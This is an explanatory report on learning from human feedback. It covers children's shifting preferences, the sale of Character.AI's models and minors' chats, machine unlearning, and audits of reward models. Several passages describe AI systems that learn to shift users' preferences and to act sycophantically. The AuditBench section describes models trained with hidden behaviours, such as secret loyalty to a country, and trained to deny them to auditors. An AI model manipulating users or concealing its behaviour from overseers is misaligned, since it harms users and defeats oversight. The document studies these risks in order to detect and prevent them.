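Suppose a child rates playing a game 9 and piano practice 4, and as an adult she would rate them 3 and 9. If the system could not affect her tastes, the developer would only have to choose between serving the child and serving the adult. But suppose the system acts once in her childhood and once in her adulthood, and each time it can give her games, give her practice or leave her alone. If it gives her practice as a child, she grows into the adult who prefers practice. If it leaves her alone, she divides her time equally between the two and becomes the same adult. If it gives her games, she keeps her childhood tastes.

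If the system gives her games both times, she becomes an adult who looks back and scores it 9 + 9 = 18, but giving her practice both times produces a different adult who also scores it 18. Each adult approves of what the system did, so asking her afterwards can't show which choice was better.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could choose. In this example they lead to different plans.

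| Objective | Whose ratings count | Best plan, childhood then adulthood |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her ratings at each age | Games, games |
| Final reward | The adult's, for both periods | Games twice or practice twice |
| Initial reward | The child's, for both periods | Games, games |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at each age without the system | Games, practice |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her ratings at each age, if the system leaves her development unchanged | Leave her alone, practice |
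| Myopic reward | Her current ratings, ignoring the future | Games, games |
| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen self, here the adult who prefers practice | Practice, practice |
| ParetoUD | Those of both selves, neither of whom may lose out | An equal split |

Using the child's initial ratings can cause what Carroll and colleagues call lock-in, in which the system keeps her as she was when it learned her preferences, even though this approach may seem to protect her from manipulation. The natural-shifts objective doesn't treat those preferences as permanent, but it fails here in another way. It gives her games as a child, then practice chosen to suit the adult she would have become without the system. Because the games have preserved her childhood tastes, she rates the practice 4.

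ParetoUD, one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, requires every self the person could become to do at least as well as if the system did not exist. With an equal split, the total over both periods is 13 by the child's ratings and 12 by the adult's. More games would lower the adult's total and more practice would lower the child's, so the system can't improve on leaving her alone. But if it could offer a piano game that both selves rated 7, the total would be 14 for each. For designers of children's products, looking for activities like this may be more useful than deciding which self's ratings to follow.

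Existing training methods were not designed for changing preferences, and Carroll and colleagues argue that they can reward systems for influencing people. A system that recommends videos and learns from clicks resembles the real-time objective. RLHF resembles the final or myopic objective, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. For a simple class of cases, the researchers prove that a real-time system will change someone's tastes if it plans far enough ahead and the change would allow high enough ratings afterwards. Planning over a shorter period doesn't always prevent influence, since clickbait is rewarded immediately.

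The model cannot distinguish education from corruption. If the game is replaced with a playground and piano practice with gambling, but the numbers stay the same, the same plans come out best, although few people would want a system to raise a child to gamble. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their own examples, in which a new story with the same mathematics can make objectionable influence seem welcome. They also assume that the developer knows each self's ratings and how they will change, which nobody knows about a real nine-year-old. They point out that this strengthens their conclusion, because the choice remains difficult even with perfect information.

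### What she would want if she had grown up farther

Another approach is to follow what an improved version of the person would want. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act on these wishes only where they agreed. Yudkowsky was writing about all of humanity, but parents reason similarly when they tell a child that she will thank them later.

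Carroll and colleagues treat this as a privileged reward, and their criticisms of that objective apply to it. Someone still has to decide which changes would improve a person. A system that serves the ideal self may push the real person further from it, and that self may be impossible for anyone to become. In the piano example, the child could also grow up into either of two adults with opposite tastes, and the condition that she had "grown up farther" does not determine which one the system should consult.

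In 1994, the philosopher David Sobel raised a deeper objection to earlier theories that define a person's good by what she would want with full information. He doubted that anyone could fully appreciate all the lives open to her, because she can live some of them only if she has not experienced others.

Yudkowsky's condition that the wishes must agree is a partial answer. Nearly every adult the child might become would presumably be glad that she had learned to read and that nobody had harmed her. That agreement is enough to justify some rules for a children's chatbot, but it does not settle questions on which those adults might differ, such as how much she should practise the piano.

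### Options for handling children's feedback

The simplest option is to exclude children's feedback. If the company can tell which users are children, this avoids training on immature signals, but the system may then treat every user as an adult. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, gave 13 language models 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. When nothing in the prompt showed that the user was a child, another model rated 88% of the answers unsuitable for a child's stage of development. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people who use Character.AI, warns against designing safety measures around imagined rather than actual behaviour. However, developers can study how children use a system without training it on their reactions.

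A developer could instead give children's ratings less weight. In the piano example, suppose the child's ratings have weight w and the adult's have weight 1 − w. Games then score 3 + 6w and practice scores 9 − 5w. Games win if w is above about 55%, so the developer decides the result by choosing the weight. The adult's ratings also don't exist yet, so the developer would have to use ratings from other adults, who may have grown up very differently. Weighting makes more sense as a response to misreporting. A user who gives everything the top score provides little information at any age, and the developer can detect this from the ratings alone.

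Using children's feedback only in services for children makes it more representative of the users, but a toy trained to please nine-year-olds is still optimized for real-time reward. Children are good judges of whether they understood an explanation, whether a voice is too fast and whether a toy gets its own name wrong, but their approval is a worse guide to how long a toy should keep them playing.

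The remaining option is for adults to write rules based on developmental science. Arif and colleagues wrote a scoring guide that draws on Piaget and other psychologists. Answers score higher for simple language, emotional support and advice to involve a trusted adult when needed. A child psychologist and a second reviewer with psychology training checked the guide. The researchers had a language model score answers against the guide and suggest improvements, then trained a new model, KIDLlama, on the revised answers. But telling existing models that the user was 7 to 11 years old was enough on its own to raise their scores by 1.67 points on a five-point scale. A language model gave these scores, so they measure how well the answers followed the guide, not how much they helped children.

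OpenAI also uses written rules for teenagers under 18, which it added to its Model Spec in December 2025. Under these rules, the model should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage support from people offline, and treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults. Because such rules don't depend on a teenager's approval, they have an advantage when she would give a thumbs-up to something harmful, but they rely on adults being right about what teenagers need.

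Researchers have seldom checked whether such protections work. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. For most of the risks, researchers had only proposed protections. They had built few and evaluated even fewer. The evaluations often measured technical performance rather than whether young people came to less harm.

Short tests could also miss gradual influence. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 days of conversation between AI companions and users at different stages of development. The average safety score ended at or above its first-day level in only 38% to 56% of trials, depending on the model. Part of this decline may come from how they measured it, since a companion with a perfect score on the first day could not improve.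 The users were also simulated, so the study can't show how real children would change.

A sensible compromise would let adults set limits and let children make choices within them. The limits could cover what the child would want almost regardless of the kind of adult she becomes, such as protection from abuse and help learning to think for herself. Within them, children could decide on a toy's job, its jokes and its manners, as they did with ToyTalk. The developer could ask them years later what they thought of the result, although the toy might have influenced their answers.

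## Character.AI and the use of minors' conversations

Adults can limit what a chatbot learns from children only if they know which users are children and what it has already learned from them. Both are hard to determine for Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters such as a cartoon hero or a therapist. Former Google engineers founded its developer, Character Technologies, in 2021, and the company let teenagers chat freely with the characters until November 2025. In 2026 it settled lawsuits from families who blamed the chatbots for young users' suicides and self-harm. The company is now bankrupt and is selling its models and its users' chats together.

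### The sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. The company's chief executive blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit, and investors' worries about lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, at least 2 million of them children.

The more widely reported figure of 21 million is the number of American accounts, including inactive ones. It comes from the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia, who objected to the sale in late November. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), more than 2.1 million of these accounts are registered to minors. The data for sale also included IP addresses and the risk scores the company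 gave users it flagged.

Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm that was one day old at the time. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the deal needed a court order to transfer the chats without asking users again. The states objected that the buyer could resell the data and ignore requests to delete it, although Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. They asked the court to keep children's chats out of any sale. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

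Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026). Its backer is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The judge had made the company disclose the backer, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of Character.AI's technology, which does not include users' chats.

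Reports differ on whether the winning bid includes minors' data. The News International reported that it does. But in its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Adults' chats will move with the app so that adults can keep using it. The announcement is better evidence of the terms, but it leaves unclear whether they changed after the states objected. The judge has not yet approved the sale and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. An independent privacy ombudsman is also reviewing the sale for the court.

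Even if the company keeps its promise, some minors' chats could still reach the buyer. Until late 2025, Character.AI accepted whatever birth date a user typed, so a fourteen-year-old who claimed to be twenty may still have an adult's account. A woman who is nineteen now may have written most of her chats at sixteen. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) quotes the states' filing, which covers chats that people wrote as minors. The company's promise instead refers to the accounts of "under-18 users".

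The AI models are also part of the sale. If they were trained on minors' conversations, the buyer will get the results of that training even if it never receives the conversations.

### What is known about the training

Character.AI's documentation states that the company trains its models on users' interactions and that this data may contain personal information, as cited in Jones (2026), *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. The privacy policy lists training among the uses of chats and does not offer all users an opt-out, according to terms.law. Users in the European Economic Area and the UK can opt out, but only for what they write afterwards, according to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?* Large American chatbot developers also commonly train on users' chats by default.

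The claim that minors' chats were part of Character.AI's training data is still an allegation. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of using children's conversations to train its language model without parents' consent and of concealing this. It alleges that the company collected engagement metrics, "behavioral cues" and "emotional disclosures" for this purpose, and that it reused old chats for training that users had not agreed to. The public version of the complaint is heavily redacted and does not explain how the company turned any of these signals into a reward.

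The allegation is plausible because Character.AI accepted users from age 13 and did not verify ages. If it trained on chats in general, the data would have included minors' chats unless the company deliberately excluded them. It could have excluded accounts that gave an age under 18, but the public evidence does not show whether it did.

The company may be able to settle the question with its own records. Jones reports that, according to the states' filings, it told the proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. He wants the court to pause the sale until someone has examined them. Delay would be expensive, because the company said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. But the records should be much easier to check now than after a new owner has trained the models further.

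How the company used the chats matters as much as whether it used them. On Character.AI, a user can swipe past a reply to get another, which is close to choosing between two answers. Suppose a fourteen-year-old tells a character about a quarrel with her mother and swipes until it takes her side. If the company trained on such choices, the model could learn to take the user's side in family quarrels, including with adults. If the company only removed names from her messages and trained the model to predict the text, her swipes would have had less influence on the model's replies.

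### Children's data and American law

The main federal law in this area, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, protects children under 13. A company that aims its service at these children, or knows that a user is under 13, generally needs a parent's verified consent before it collects the child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its rule under this law in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the changes.

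Parents can now let a service use their child's data without also letting it share the data with other companies, unless the service cannot work without sharing it. The FTC explained that this exception does not cover sharing data to train or develop AI, which requires separate consent. A toy maker that wants to send children's conversations to an AI company for training must ask parents about that specifically. If it trains its own model, it does not need separate consent, but it still needs ordinary parental consent and cannot keep the data indefinitely.

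The FTC had already objected to companies keeping children's data for training. In 2023, it and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and failing to delete all of the data when parents asked. Amazon had said it kept the recordings partly to improve Alexa's speech recognition. It agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain recordings and inactive child accounts, and stop improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete. The settlement did not require Amazon to destroy the models it had already trained.

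An earlier order did cover models. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled charges that Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight, had collected their data without proper parental consent. Jones notes that WW had to destroy the children's data and any models or algorithms built with it. The FTC imposed a similar requirement on Everalbum, a photo app, for models built with users' biometric data. The attorneys general cite such cases in their objection to the Character.AI sale, and Jones reports that they asked the judge to exclude both sensitive data and models trained on it.

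These orders show that a regulator can demand that a company delete a model, but they came from settlements with particular companies and do not oblige a bankruptcy judge to order deletion. The federal children's law also does not cover users aged 13 to 17, whom Character.AI officially allowed on its platform. States rely largely on their own consumer protection and privacy laws for these users.

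### Why a model cannot simply forget

Deleting a conversation from a company's servers does not change a model that has already trained on it. Subtracting the change that the conversation made to the model does not work either, because each step of training depends on the steps before it. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and each message moves it halfway towards a target. A child's message with a target of 8 moves it to 4, and an adult's message with a target of 4 then leaves it there. Subtracting the child's step of 4 gives 0, but training on the adult's message alone would have given 2.

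The reliable way to remove a child's data from a model is to retrain the model without it, which is expensive for a large model. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed making this cheaper by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their predictions. With 20 equal parts, removing one child's messages means retraining one model, or about 5% of the work. But if the company has to remove every minor's messages and they are spread across all 20 parts, it must retrain all 20 models. It could put all minors' data in one part from the start, but only if it knew who the minors were.

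Faster methods adjust the trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on the data. It is hard to prove that these methods have worked, because researchers have found that further training or a differently worded prompt can bring back information that appeared to have been removed.

It is harder to check whether a model has lost a learned value than whether it has lost a fact. A tester can try to make a model reveal a child's phone number, but a slight tendency to take the user's side could have come from children, adults or both. The clearest test would compare the model with one trained without the children's data, which again means retraining. Deleting a reward model trained on minors' reactions also doesn't remove their influence from a chatbot already trained with it.

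Destroying every model built on the data avoids these problems, but it also destroys what the models learned from adults who had agreed to the training. This loss is easier to justify if a company broke the law or ignored warnings than if a few children got past a careful age check.

### Guessing who is a child

Character.AI began checking ages in late 2025. Kentucky alleges that children can still get around the checks by entering a false birth date. Age prediction, in which a model estimates a user's age from her messages and activity, could find some of these children, but it can also mistake adults for minors.

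Suppose 2.1 million of 21 million accounts belong to minors, and a system correctly identifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults. These accuracy rates are invented, and the true number of minors is probably higher than the number registered.

| Actual users | Classified as minors | Classified as adults |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 1.89 million | 0.21 million |
| Adults | 1.89 million | 17.01 million |

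Half of the accounts that the system flags as underage would belong to adults. About 1.2% of the remaining accounts would belong to minors, down from 10% before filtering. A stricter threshold would catch more minors but also misclassify more adults.

The best threshold depends on what the company does with the prediction. If it blocks an adult from chatting, she may have to upload an identity document to get back in. If it only leaves her chats out of training, she may never notice, and the company still has millions of other chats. So the company can exclude the chats of anyone who might be a minor from training, even if it lets some of them keep using the app.

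The mistakes would be systematic, however. A system that looks for simple sentences or talk of cartoons might exclude adults who like cartoons or are still learning English, making the remaining feedback less representative. The minors it missed would tend to be those who write like adults or lie convincingly about their age. Their share of the data would be small, but Williams and Carroll's experiment suggests that even a small group can affect the model's behaviour if the model can recognise its members. Age prediction also requires the company to analyse the messages of the children it is trying to protect.

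### Leaving children out

Excluding minors' data from training protects their privacy and keeps out immature signals, but it also removes evidence about how well the system serves them. In the Alexa case, the FTC explained that children's speech patterns and accents differ from adults', so their recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand them. A voice assistant trained only on adults would probably misunderstand children more often.

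A company that bans minors may still learn from them. The teenagers most determined to keep using Character.AI can claim to be adults, and the company may then train on their chats as if adults had written them. Before the ban, it could at least identify the teenagers who had given their real age and analyse their reactions separately.

A safer way to get evidence is to study a smaller group of children, with their consent and their parents', without training the system on their reactions. Researchers would know the children's ages and could delete a child's conversation without retraining the model. If the study showed, for example, that nine-year-olds did not understand an explanation, developers could rewrite the instructions or hire adults to write better examples.

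Such studies cost more than collecting chats from an app, and they are too small to reveal rare problems. They may also miss the children a developer most needs to hear from. A teenager who confides in a chatbot because she can't talk to her parents is unlikely to ask them to sign a consent form.

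## Audits of what reward models have learned

Outsiders who can run a company's models can examine what those models learned, even if the company never discloses whose feedback it used. A reward model is easier to audit than a chatbot because it will score any answer, while a chatbot may refuse to discuss topics such as abortion or reply differently each time. Elle (2025) used such scores in *Reward Model Perspectives* to measure whose opinions seven reward models favoured.

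### Turning survey questions into opinions

Elle took 493 questions from surveys of the American public by the Pew Research Center, which also recorded respondents' age, income, religion, politics and other traits. One question asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. The reward model receives the question with each possible answer in turn and scores each pair. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

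P(answer) = exp(r_answer) / Σ exp(r)

Here is how this might look with invented scores and an invented group of respondents.

| Answer | Score | Reward model's share | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will definitely happen | 2 | 64% | 10% |
| Will probably happen | 1 | 24% | 30% |
| Will probably not happen | 0 | 9% | 40% |
| Will definitely not happen | −1 | 3% | 20% |

Elle treats the shares as the reward model's opinion and compares them with the group's. Because these answers are ordered, the comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the shares would have to move along the scale to turn one column into the other. The average move here is 1.19 steps out of a possible 3, so the alignment is 1 − 1.19/3, or 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. The reward model's overall alignment with the group is the average over all the questions. Elle also compares the reward models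 with PRISM's participants, using a distance measure for unordered answers.

### Whose opinions came closest

The seven reward models were openly available, dated from around 2023, and had scored well on a standard benchmark. Their alignment with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of the two Pythia models. The scores varied more between reward models than between the groups Elle compared them with.

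The order of the groups was more consistent. On the Pew questions, the reward models' rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for citizens and non-citizens. The reward models came closest to the views of people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. Elle reports these gaps mainly as ranks, so their size is hard to judge.

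A reward model can have high alignment with a group without favoring the same answers. If the reward model in the table had given all four answers the same score, each would have a share of 25%, and its alignment with the group would rise from 0.60 to 0.90. Pythia's 0.930 could therefore partly reflect similar scores across the answers. This could also explain some of the ranking, since people with extreme views probably agree with one another more than most groups do, which would put their answers further from an even split. Reporting the alignment of a model that scores all answers equally alongside the others would help to settle this.

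It is also unclear whether these opinions reach users, because Elle did not train any chatbots with the seven models to find out.

### Stereotypes and steering

Elle's stereotype tests had clearer standards. In one example from the BBQ benchmark, a Christian man and a Muslim man flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, unless the text adds that the Christian man confessed. Beaver never gave "unknown" the highest score. When Elle ignored that option, Beaver still scored the stereotyped answer higher on 60% of the questions where the text contradicted the stereotype.

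Another model, UltraRM, did well on BBQ but favoured stereotypes on a second benchmark, StereoSet, in which the reward model scores three possible continuations of a sentence: one stereotyped, one that goes against the stereotype and one irrelevant. UltraRM preferred the stereotyped continuation for every demographic group. It could apparently use the evidence in a passage, but relied on stereotypes when there was none. A developer who ran only BBQ would have missed the problem. Several other models scored the irrelevant sentences about as highly as the rest, which suggests poor understanding more than prejudice.

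Elle tested whether a developer can correct a reward model's opinions by telling it whom to represent. Each prompt used a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the person's background with the answer filled in. The prompts had statistically significant but small effects on alignment, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15, and most of the reward models matched the group better without them. On StereoSet, the prompts made two models more likely to favour stereotypes and one less likely.

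Elle did not test why steering failed. One likely reason is that reward models usually learn from pooled choices with no description of who made them, so they are not trained to apply different standards to different people. Personas slightly improved results in RLHI, but those personas described a user's own tastes, which may be more useful to a reward model than the user's age or income.

### Reading the preference data

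Auditing a reward model does not reveal which feedback taught it to favour something. For that, researchers can examine the preference data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to do this without deciding in advance what to look for:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's.
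2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns 32 features that describe these differences, using about four for any one pair.
3. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis".
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the answers are equally long.

Before anyone chooses between the answers, the first three steps show what the data could measure. PRISM's answers differed mostly in style, tone and whether the chatbot engaged with the question. Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. A developer could therefore check whether the answers are too alike before paying people to compare them.

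On LMArena, a public site where people vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were harmful. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of cases on a safety test, compared with 25% for random guessing. Movva and colleagues then reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other abilities. Because they changed only those votes, the improvement is good evidence that the votes had caused much of the problem.

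The features can be misleading when read without the conversations they came from. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. The answers had often brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant, so the drop does not necessarily show indifference to the environment. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

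*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) summarises preference data as a short list of written principles. A language model suggests principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges similar suggestions, tests how well each predicts the recorded choices, and keeps the best. To check that the principles came from the data and not from the language model's biases, the researchers reversed every choice in one dataset. A language model given the resulting principles agreed with 61% of reversed choices it had not seen, compared with 34% without them.

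A list of principles is easy to read, but different lists can fit the same choices. Movva and colleagues also report that this method missed the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals.

Researchers can also check the data for a trait they already suspect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured whether people preferred answers that agreed with the user. In high-stakes conversations, the difference in agreeability between preferred and rejected answers was 16.3% on LMArena, 2.9% in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, and 1.8% in Community Alignment. Human feedback rewards agreement more in some datasets than in others, so a developer worried about sycophancy has reason to check each dataset before mixing them.

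### Searching for a planted behaviour

OpenAI's release tests missed sycophancy in April 2025 because none of them measured it. Auditing a model is harder when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Researchers can measure how well auditors do this by planting a behaviour in a model without telling them what it is. Anthropic tried this with teams of people in 2025. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the task to an AI investigator so that they could repeat it thousands of times.

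Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users or secret loyalty to a country. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. Further training taught the models to deny the behaviour when asked. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit counted as a success if another model judged any guess correct.

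With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text instead of chat. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings helped less, and one of them lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

The investigator found flattery easily because it appeared in ordinary replies. Deference to users was harder to find. The investigator identified it in only 17 of 64 audits by chat, but in 41 when also given a set of longer test conversations to read. This suggests that audits for sycophancy should include conversations in which the user pushes back, since a single reply may not reveal deference.

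The 58% may overstate what an auditor could achieve in practice. Most of the improvement came from models that had learned from documents. Among models that had learned from example conversations, which is closer to learning from feedback, the improvement largely disappeared after the stronger form of training in denial. A real auditor also has no answer key, so even if one of the ten guesses were right, someone would have to investigate the other nine. But a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, which is a small model by current standards, might find more.

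### Observing values in use

Researchers can also study the values a system expresses once people are using it. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended more on judgement than on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude, rather than people, read the conversations and label the values in its replies, such as "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships.

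Huang and colleagues compiled a list of 3,307 values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, and Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0%, typically when someone wanted harmful or explicit content. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed one of those values itself in 20.1% of cases. The researchers say further research would be needed to tell whether this is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy.

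Human reviewers found that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. But the researchers acknowledge that Claude might be inclined to see helpfulness in its own replies. Their method also needs many real conversations, so it cannot check a model before release.

A follow-up study, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), compared three newer models in 20 languages. It reduced the long list to four scales, including one from warmth to rigour. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the user's own values, the researchers found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. They point out that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of how good it is.

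These average differences are small compared with the variation between conversations. The four scales captured only 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments. The Decoder also notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the comparison, assigned the labels. And since the study observed the finished models, it can't show whether human feedback or another part of training caused the differences.

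### When a short test is enough

All these audits leave open the possibility that one more question would have exposed a fault. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, asked when a machine could prove itself by passing a short test, much as a driver does. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With two features, φ₁ and φ₂, it is

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂

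If a person prefers A to B, a machine that shares this preference must have weights for which

w₁[φ₁(A) − φ₁(B)] + w₂[φ₂(A) − φ₂(B)] > 0

On a graph of w₁ against w₂, the boundary of this condition is a straight line through the origin. The machine's answer rules out every pair of weights on one side of the line, a region called a half-space.

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a flawed business plan, and the chatbot can send one of four replies. A person rates each reply for accuracy and kindness, and gives both features a weight of 1.

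| Reply | Accuracy | Kindness | Total for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid and kind | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Flattering | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Blunt | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Vague | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The test checks whether the chatbot prefers the reply that is both candid and kind to each of the others. The chatbot's choices depend only on the ratio and signs of the weights, so the possible weightings can be represented as directions on a circle around the origin. Each correct answer rules out some of those directions.

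| Preferred to | Condition on the weights | Part of the circle left |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2w₁ + w₂ > 0 | 50% |
| Flattering | 2w₁ − w₂ > 0 | 35% |
| Blunt | −w₁ + 2w₂ > 0 | 10% |

A chatbot passes if it gives kindness between half and twice the weight it gives accuracy. It will then choose the same reply as the person, even if its weights differ from hers. A chatbot that gives kindness three times the weight of accuracy fails the second question, because it scores the flattering reply 10 and the candid and kind one 9. The first question is unnecessary, because any weights that pass the other two also pass it. Brown and colleagues remove such questions to keep the test short. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, one of their perfectly accurate tests needed only six of 100 questions. A pilot test based on real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

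Several of the proof's assumptions fail for language models. The first is that the tester knows which situations the machine will face. A chatbot with weights of 1 for accuracy and 1.5 for kindness passes the test above. But suppose it could also send a reply with an accuracy of 2 and a kindness of 2.8. The person would score this reply 4.8 and still prefer the candid and kind one, but the chatbot would prefer the new reply, scoring it 6.2 against 6. Real chatbots can write an unlimited number of replies. Brown and colleagues did prove that two questions can cover infinitely many environments, but only if the tester can build any environment and see everything the machine would do in it.

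The person and the machine must also share the same features. The weighted sum is a smaller obstacle, because a typical reward model's last layer computes one, but that layer's inputs are thousands of learned numbers that nobody has fully translated into qualities such as kindness. Movva and colleagues' readable features captured about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing, so a test based on them could miss whatever the rest represents.

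Finally, a machine's answers in the test predict its behaviour elsewhere only if it always chooses what its reward ranks highest. A reward model nearly meets this condition, since it normally gives the same text the same score. A chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next, and the AuditBench models show that a chatbot can be trained to deny what it does.

### What to check against

Brown and colleagues treat the person's reward as the correct answer, but auditors of a chatbot's reward model have no such answer to compare it with. To say that the model learned the wrong thing, they need a standard that does not come from the same feedback. Elle says that the opinion questions have no correct answers, so an alignment of 0.732 with the public is not in itself a fault. Movva and colleagues call the LMArena votes against refusals misaligned. That judgement is sensible, but it rests on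 their view of safety, because the reward model had learned what the voters wanted.

An auditor can compare a reward model's scores with the judgements of people whose feedback the developer did not use in training. This can show whether the model has learned more than the quirks of its own raters, but the result depends on which people the auditor asks. New LMArena voters would probably dislike refusals, as earlier voters did, while HH-RLHF's raters preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests. Some of the answers people give may also not express settled views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

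An auditor could instead ask people what they think after more time or reflection, since first impressions are often mistaken. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that raters judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, and raters could correct this error by looking again with the facts at hand. But people can also change their minds for reasons unrelated to better judgement, including the influence of the system under audit. In the piano example, each of the two adults the child could become would approve of the system that had shaped her.

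Written principles avoid this problem because they don't change with the user's mood or the chatbot's influence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants Claude to have, and an auditor can compare Claude's behaviour with it. Passing such an audit would show that Claude has the character the company wanted, but not that this character is the right one. General principles also leave many cases undecided. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the constitution lists warmth and honesty among Claude's core values but does not specify how these should vary between languages. An auditor who finds that Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian therefore can't tell from the constitution whether either version is wrong.
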